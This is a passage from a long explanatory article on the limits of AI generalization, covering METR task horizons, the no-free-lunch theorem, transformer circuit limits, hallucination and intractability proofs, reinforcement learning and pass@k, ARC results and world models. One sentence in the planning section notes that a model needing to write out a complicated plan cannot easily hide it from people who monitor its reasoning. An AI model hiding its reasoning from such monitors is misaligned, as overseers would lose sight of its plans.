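These numbers also fit Ord's model badly. At a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should fall to about 21% and 23% to about 5%, but the reported figures for the longer tasks were 35% and 13%. Success on real work declines with length more slowly than the model predicts, as it does on METR's tasks. The large differences between kinds of work again suggest a mixture of failure rates.

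OpenAI and METR base task lengths on different people. OpenAI's estimates concern work in its own research projects, while METR times people who are new to the task. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. At the upper end of that range, a task of two to four hours at OpenAI would take METR's testers 20 to 40 hours. This would explain most of the gap between an agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and one with a 50% time horizon of a working week.

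The gap at 80% success is harder to explain this way. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he infers from the models' general capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer. These are one commentator's estimates, and he extrapolated the longer horizons rather than measuring them directly. Still, a tenfold difference between specialists and newcomers would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Real work probably includes many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context or an unclear request.

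METR's November report included work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

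## Do mathematical results set limits on generalization?

METR's measurements describe particular systems, and a later model may do better. But a mathematical proof applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet. Existing proofs show that there are limits to how well any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and suggest that no method can solve the hardest planning problems quickly. Some researchers have claimed much more, including that language models will always hallucinate and that nobody can create human-like intelligence by training on data. How much these results matter for real systems depends on the assumptions behind the results.

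### Four garments and two rules

Suppose the laundry machine can only tell whether a garment is white or red, and cotton or wool. It has three training examples:

| Garment | Basket |
|---|---|
| White cotton | hot |
| White wool | cold |
| Red cotton | cold |
| Red wool | ? |

The rule "cold if the garment is red or wool" fits all three examples. So does "cold if the garment is red or wool, but hot if it is both". The two rules give different answers for the red jumper. A person would choose cold because she knows that heat shrinks wool and makes red dye run, but neither fact is in the examples.

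There are 16 ways to assign the four kinds of garment to two baskets, and two of them fit the examples. If all 16 are equally likely, a method is right about the jumper half the time whether it answers "cold" or "hot". The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in its best-known form in 1996, extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible assignments, every learning method has the same error on inputs outside its training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that Wolpert leaves out the training inputs because a method could get those right just by storing them.

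The proof pairs each possible assignment of answers to the unseen inputs with the assignment that reverses every answer. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that a method that does well on one does equally badly on the other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through an example with three yes-or-no predictions, which have eight possible sets of right answers. Every method gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in the last. Its average error is therefore one half, even if it always gives the same answer.

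Another version of the theorem concerns the worst case instead of the average. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that for any learning method there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the method has at least a 10% chance of an error rate of 10% or more. If the method has seen no more than half the possible inputs and every way of labeling the inputs is equally likely, it gets half of the rest wrong on average, for an overall error of at least a quarter. At least one task must have an error rate at least as high as this average. Learning is therefore impossible unless something narrows down the set of possible rules.

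The theorem applies equally to people and machines, so it can't show that machines generalize worse. A person who had only the three examples would have no better grounds than the machine for choosing a basket.

It also has little bearing on ordinary tasks, because almost all the tasks in the average have no pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are 2<sup>1,000</sup> ways to answer them all, each a different task, but fewer than 2<sup>900</sup> computer programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one in 2<sup>100</sup> of these tasks can be produced by a program more than 10% shorter than a full list of the answers. Real tasks usually have far more structure, or people couldn't learn them either.

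Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that one general bias, a preference for simple rules, is enough for every interesting field. They are responding to people who often cite the no free lunch theorem to argue that designers must build in knowledge of each subject. Their method is inspired by Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that no computer can carry out exactly, so their argument is about what is possible in principle. The preference for simplicity is also an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than detailed knowledge of a subject.

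### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A more specific limit concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes every position in the text at once. A longer text therefore requires more parallel calculations without increasing the number of steps the transformer performs in sequence.

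In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compared transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are 1. They proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, if the number of gates may grow moderately with the length of the text. The proof assumes that the transformer stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real models do. A few layers of gates can then do the arithmetic in each transformer layer, so a fixed number of transformer layers needs only a fixed number of gate layers. This class of circuits is called TC<sup>0</sup>. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that do not write out intermediate steps place them within this class.

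Suppose five cups stand in a row and a model has to give their final order after a list of swaps. Most specialists believe that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass.

A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap avoids the problem, because each pass then has to apply only one swap to the order just written. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps a model may write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their main result as showing that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, when the number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the input (as a fixed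 power of it).

A transformer with no limit on its number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, each new piece of text the transformer writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape.

The limit on a single pass is real, but it does not apply to a reasoning model that writes as much as it needs, though such a model still has finite memory and time, like every computer. The limit also concerns problems that grow without end, so it doesn't rule out success on lists of any fixed length. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that adding a few layers helps a great deal with problems like the cups. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes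 ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, and doubling the list adds one more round.

### Planning without writing

These proofs show what some transformer could compute, but they don't show whether training will produce such a transformer. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how far ahead language models can plan in a single pass. Its puzzle is like a railway map on which several lines of equal length run out from a central station. The model receives a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stations, identified by random numbers, and a destination at the end of one line. It has to name the first station on the way there. The lines all look the same from the centre, so the model has to trace the route between the centre and the destination, which takes more steps on a longer line.

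The researchers counted a model as managing a given length if it did detectably better than chance. By that standard, the models managed lines of three to five steps with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, managed five steps without examples and seven with them. On five-step puzzles with ten lines and no examples, it was right about 56% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers gave it only 100 puzzles in each setting, so its limit is uncertain.

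A small transformer trained from scratch on 100,000 puzzles of a single length learned to solve three-step puzzles with up to five lines. It learned nothing useful from four-step puzzles, even with 32 layers instead of 8. After further training, the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B solved many five-step puzzles but failed at six-step ones.

The models could carry out longer plans than they could learn to make from direct training. Some that had trained only on shorter puzzles did better than chance on puzzles of up to eight steps, although no model learned anything from training directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps. Training rewarded only the right final answer, so a model that had worked out half the method got no credit. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues had already shown that small transformers can look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass if their training mixes easy and hard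 puzzles. Models that Xu and colleagues taught to write out the route backwards from the destination solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 updates to their weights.

The number of layers was therefore probably not what stopped these models. The mathematical limit on one pass does exist, but training failed well before the models reached it. The results for GPT-5.4 are weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot train it further, so the team could only add examples to its prompt. The limit matters little for most uses, since the model can write its steps down. It matters more to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, because a model that must write out a complicated plan can't easily hide it.

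### Procedures that training does not find

The difference between representing a procedure and learning it also appears in length generalization, the ability to solve problems longer than those in training. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity for strings of any length. But transformers trained on short strings usually fail on longer ones.

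In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks will cause this trouble. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language without loops, whose instructions correspond to operations that transformers learn easily. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Counting, sorting and finding the most common item all have such programs, and transformers that learned these tasks on short inputs also did well on longer ones.

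Transformers can learn to copy long lists of different items but have trouble when items repeat, as the digits do in Marcus's binary numbers. To copy a list without repeats, a model can find the item it has just written in the original list and write the next one. If that item occurs twice, this method does not determine which occurrence to follow.

Addition is also difficult because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. Zhou and colleagues had models write the answer from right to left, so that each digit depended only on two others and a carry. They also labelled the digits to show which ones belonged together. They report that changes of this kind produced the first strong length generalization on addition and parity in transformers trained from scratch.

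*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changed the network instead of the format. It repeats the same layers more times for longer problems, so the network no longer has a fixed number of steps. This worked better than the ordinary methods it was compared with on tasks such as parity, addition and copying. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a proof that training can succeed for models that write out their steps.

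The RASP-L conjecture is unproven, and the evidence for it comes mostly from small models on artificial tasks. The later successes make it hard to treat failures on longer problems as a mathematical limit on transformers. But in both cases researchers knew the right procedure and chose a format or a network to suit it. For an unfamiliar task, nobody may know which changes would help.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

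Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct answer, and assume that computer programs can produce both. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. With three models and three questions, it looks like this:

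| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The prover makes the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an infinite list of models and questions, and if every model appears in the list infinitely often, each is wrong infinitely often. A program can compute these correct answers by running the models and reversing their outputs.

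The argument is valid, but the prover chooses which answers count as correct after looking at the models. It shows that no model can be right about every computable set of answers, but not that any model must be wrong about a particular subject, such as chemistry or birthdays. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue that real models must hallucinate too, because the real world includes their formal one and is more complicated. Their conclusion holds if people use a model to answer every possible question, which nobody does.

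Their definition is also broader than the usual one. Under it, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything hallucinates on every question that has another answer, although it never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The program would not be very useful, but it would not hallucinate in the ordinary sense.

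The proof also doesn't establish how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable, but argues that their total probability can be as small as desired if a model has enough good training data. This is possible because there are infinitely many questions and nearly all of them are too long for anyone to ask. A model that answered every question of up to 1,000 words correctly could be wrong about all the longer ones and still almost never make a mistake in practice. However, "enough" data may be far more than anyone can collect, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of 20 words.

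*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the proof that language models need outside help, such as a search system or human supervision. Such help may well be useful, but the proof gives no special reason for it, because a language model with a search system is still a computer program, so the prover can add it to the list and contradict it too. Tests such as AA-Omniscience, where error rates have fallen a great deal, are a better way to measure how often real models hallucinate.

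### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make an even stronger claim. They argue that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast that it is impossible in practice. Any system that people build in the next few decades would therefore be at best a "decoy".

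They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She needs to find a program of limited size that sometimes behaves as a person might. More exactly, in a random situation *s*, her program *A* has to satisfy

probability that *A*(*s*) is a human-like behaviour ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

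Here |*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, |*B<sub>s</sub>*| is the number that people might show in that situation, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε is allowed to shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. Her method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds often enough.

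The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives labeled strings of 0s and 1s, with a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable in general, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

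Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, someone could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. Better-than-chance results would mean that a perfect program exists, while repeated failure would mean that no good program does. This would solve the problem quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

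Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess. Her method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so her success would not contradict Hirahara.

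Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with other tasks. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, although machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, but specialists have known this in outline since the 1980s.

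One possible defence of the proof is that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy replies that the steps people write down would then be part of the data and could make the procedure easier to learn. People may also mostly carry out procedures that somebody has already described. Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour exactly and showing that no learner has a bias suited well enough to learning it.

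Existing models also make the claim hard to accept as it stands. If the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote, language models do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns increasingly complex situations, so success at one level of complexity does not refute it. They also predict that rigorous tests will always reveal large differences between AI systems and people. That may be true, but it does not follow from the proof.

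Children learn much of their behaviour from other people, so at least one kind of learner has biases suited to the task. But evolution took a very long time to produce those biases, and engineers may not be able to find or replace them. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like intelligence, and he agrees with van Rooij's team that nobody has proved it inevitable.

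## Can better training or system design remove the limits?

Researchers have tried to make AI systems generalize better with larger datasets, reinforcement learning, methods that let a system keep learning during a task, and combinations of learned and handwritten programs. Several of these methods have fixed failures that critics expected to last. Most work best when developers know in advance what kind of problem the system will face.

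### Larger models and broader data

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict a huge collection of text. Broader pretraining makes fewer inputs new, as internet sketches did for CLIP. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, roughly as

error ∝ computing<sup>−0.05</sup>.

Ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times as much. These figures apply to text much like the training text, so they do not predict how a larger model will handle an unfamiliar task.

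Chollet thinks size alone barely helps there. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he points out that models as large as GPT-4.5 still solved only about 10% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Chollet (2025) concluded in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The scores support him about pretraining alone. But the reasoning models that soon did far better also start from pretrained models, and ARC Prize (2025) considers their performance tied to how well the underlying model knows the field.

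Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much prior exposure a model needs for later reinforcement learning to work. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. One setting was rare in pretraining and appeared only in the simplest problems. When it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to reason in that setting, even though half the reinforcement learning problems used it. At 1%, which is still about 100 million of the ten billion tokens, the training worked, even on problems with 20 operations.

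### Pass@k and the dispute over reinforcement learning

Reasoning models improve mainly through reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each answer gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

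Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers to a problem are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 15% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%.

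This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent at problems they could already solve now and then. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is 87%. A model that almost always fails on its first attempt may therefore solve the problem if it can keep trying.

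Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but its average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the models they started from (the base models) overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six training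 algorithms gave similar results.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess right. Answers in AIME, a US school mathematics competition that the team used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' working on problems they rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. The base models also caught up in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because code has to pass a series of tests.

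Other studies have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) got better single answers from base models without training them, by changing the sampling method to favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

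Reinforcement learning is still useful despite these results. Without a verifier, a high pass@100 is little help, because a person who receives 100 different answers still has to find the right one. But when Lean checks every proof, extra attempts are valuable, and training that removes rare solutions could do harm.

### Reports of new abilities

In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They used their method, ProRL, to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported gains at many values of *k*, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt.

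*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an individual researcher, compared 20 publicly released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Tests cut a model off at a fixed length, so a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to finish in time. Yang therefore divided each gain into finishing more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Solving such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. When Yang checked 144 apparently new physics solutions, only five held up. The ProRL model's entire gain on physics came from finishing in time.

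Yang's study weakens the case that long training broadly expands what a model can solve, but it didn't test puzzles, so it doesn't refute ProRL's claims about them. All 20 models were also built from models that already wrote out long reasoning, so further training may have had less to add.

Zhang and colleagues offer the best explanation of the conflicting results. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, then gave them reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems in the original range, but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42 percentage points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. An answer counted only if every step was right, so guessing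 can't explain the gain. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, but nobody has this much control over a large model's training data.

The order of training stages may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that pass@k stops improving when a model has already imitated correct solutions to the same questions, because little is left to discover.

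A teacher can supply solutions that a model never finds by itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts, then showed it worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond that limit before resuming reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more of those problems raises a model's average across the benchmarks by about one percentage point. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k.

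Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, did without the teacher by generating new problems during training. Their method favours problem settings that the model can solve but usually doesn't, and creates new settings by making small changes to them. On a task about the probabilities of dice rolls, it reached 71.8% accuracy after 500 updates, compared with 33.3% for the best competing method. It scored 72.6% with four dice and 20.7% with five, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5% on both. This is good evidence that a fixed set of problems can limit a model. It doesn't settle the argument with Yue, because Faro and colleagues did not report pass@k or check what the starting model could do in many attempts. The method also needs a program that generates the right kind of problem, and nobody will have written one for a task they didn't foresee.

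Whether a base model can already solve a problem is partly a matter of degree, because the model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. About one attempt in a million succeeds, so no realistic test would reveal the ability. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

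### Learning from the puzzle itself

Test-time adaptation changes a model, its notes or its search while the model works on a new problem. Test-time training, the strongest form, changes the model's weights too. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with three example pairs gives a program little to train on, but the program can rotate and reflect the grids to get 24 pairs, then swap colours to get many more. It trains a copy of the model on these pairs, applies the copy to the test grid, and discards it before the next puzzle.

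In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used test-time training to raise a language model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by up to six times. The ARChitects also used it to win that year's ARC Prize competition with a score of 53.5%. The 2025 competition used the harder ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC won with a model that scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. NVARC combined test-time training with a large amount of artificial practice data. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not bound by the competition's limits on computing, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

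Search can improve results without changing the model's weights. In a refinement loop, a model proposes a solution, the system checks it against the puzzle's examples, and the model uses the errors to try again. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% this way, but the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to about $30. ARC Prize noted that such loops need a reliable source of feedback and that those built so far worked only in particular fields.

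Two entries from 2025 used networks thousands of times smaller than a typical language model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights. It starts with a rough answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats both steps up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and searches for the shortest description of the examples, counting both the information in the network and the corrections to its output. A rule such as "fill the blue outline with yellow" takes much less information than a list of every cell, so a short description is likely to contain the rule. CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and solved 20%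 of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This result gives some practical support to Lattimore and Hutter's argument for generally preferring simple rules.

These results show that a system can infer some unfamiliar rules without training on internet text, but they are weaker evidence that scale is unnecessary in general. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network trained on many altered versions of ARC puzzles, and Liao built the symmetries of coloured grids into his, so both had useful priors in Chollet's sense. Both networks can solve only puzzles of this kind. Large language models later passed 95% on both tests, so the small networks' main advantage is how little computing and data they use.

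### Memory and learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what happens during a conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same weights, whereas an employee who learns how a client likes reports written still knows it a month later.

The simplest remedy is to store notes outside the model and give the model the relevant ones later. This can be very effective, as results with OpenAI's memory system on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and one model's notes can help another. But someone or something has to choose what to record, and notes work best for knowledge that can be put into words. A radiologist, for example, couldn't pass on her skill at spotting tumours in a few pages of notes.

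Updating the weights could store such skills, but training on new material often damages old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind tried to prevent it by minimizing

error on the new task + (λ/2) Σ *F<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>i</sub>*\*)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *w<sub>i</sub>*\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F<sub>i</sub>* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes important weights harder to change. A single network trained this way learned a series of Atari games and kept much of its skill at earlier games, though it played worse than separate networks trained on one game each. Mixing old examples into the new training data also helps, but a system that learns for years needs to keep or regenerate more and more of them.

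Continual learning also makes test results less reliable. A hospital can approve a diagnostic model after checking its errors, but if the model's weights change every night, test results from Monday may not apply on Friday. This gives developers a reason to prefer storing what a model learns in notes, which people can read and delete.

### Learned world models

Astra's notes on the ARC games were world models written in words, but a neural network can also learn a world model from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, learned one each for chess, Go and shogi. It matched or beat a program that had the rules of these games, without being given the rules to use in its search. Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without copying human players.

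Both systems were trained extensively in the environment where they were tested. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is better evidence of transfer. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In 2025 Meta reported that robots using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with success rates of 65–80%. These tasks were short and much simpler than the work of a cook or a carer.

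World models, like other learned models, are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. FourCastNet, in effect a world model of the atmosphere, could not forecast hurricanes stronger than those in its training data. Planning can make this problem worse, because a search for the plan with the best predicted result tends to favor plans whose results the model overestimates. Dreamer and MuZero could correct such mistakes by acting and observing the results, but a robot near a staircase cannot experiment as freely because it could fall.

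### Neural networks with symbolic programs

A language model can work with exact programs besides planners. In AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind presented in 2024, a symbolic program derived everything it could from the given facts of a geometry problem. If that didn't solve the problem, a language model proposed a new point or line, and the program tried again. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the symbolic program alone solved 14.

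Chollet proposes a more general combination, in which a neural network would extract reusable ideas from past problems and store them in a library. For a new problem, the network would suggest promising ideas from the library, and a search program would assemble them into a solution. Several entries in the 2025 ARC competition resemble parts of this design. Eric Pang's system wrote solutions in Python and built up a library of useful functions. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, trained a language model on its own searches for programs and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

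The symbolic part may matter less as the learned part improves. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary prose, without a geometry program or Lean. These results make it hard to argue that a system needs a symbolic part to find the answer. Exact checking is still useful, because a reader can't tell from a model's confident prose which step is wrong.

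### Researchers who want a different approach

Marcus has argued for decades that networks need explicit symbols and rules as well as learned associations. In July 2025 he claimed that reasoning models which run code had vindicated him, since a code interpreter is a symbolic program. He has a point about the value of such tools, but the language model itself determines what code to write and how to interpret the output, and Marcus had expected people to design much more of the structure. GPT-6 Astra also solved most ARC-AGI-3 games using only written notes.

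Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models plan better than earlier ones but denies that their chains of thought are reasoning in the usual sense. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained small models to solve mazes using written search steps, then replaced the steps with ones from unrelated mazes. The models did about as well, and sometimes better. This shows that intermediate text can be useful without describing a valid argument, but it does not show that the text is irrelevant in large models, whose working sometimes contains a correct proof that people can check. His advice to verify every plan holds whether or not he is right about chains of thought.

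LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. Besides his argument about accumulating errors, he says that text carries too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through her eyes, or 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in all. That is roughly as much data as the training text of a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of how much she can learn from it. People who are blind from birth also acquire common sense, and many current language models train on images and video as well as text. LeCun's argument is more persuasive for robots, which have to predict exactly how things move.

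In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described language models as a dead end because they learn what people would say instead of what happens when they act, and because they stop learning once they are deployed. Patel replied that imitation could be a good starting point for learning from experience. Training on checkable tasks partly answers the objection to imitation, since it gives a model a goal and real feedback. The objection that models stop learning after deployment still applies to any model with fixed weights.

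Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but is less promising than one who does well after 100 hours. He doubted that evolution fully explains the difference, because people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have evolved. He expected the answer to come from new research on how models learn, and guessed that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

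The difference Sutskever describes may not matter to a company, which can generate the 10,000 hours of practice once and sell the result to millions of customers. This works for common tasks with clear feedback, but it is much less useful for a new disease or an unusual legal dispute, where there may be only a few cases to learn from.

Chollet is also concerned with efficient learning. He compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, he accepted that test-time adaptation had given AI systems some ability to handle new problems. In 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for human-level AI from about ten years to about five. He still wants to combine neural networks with program search, although language models have since mastered his published tests without the kind of library he described.

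### Those who expect current methods to suffice

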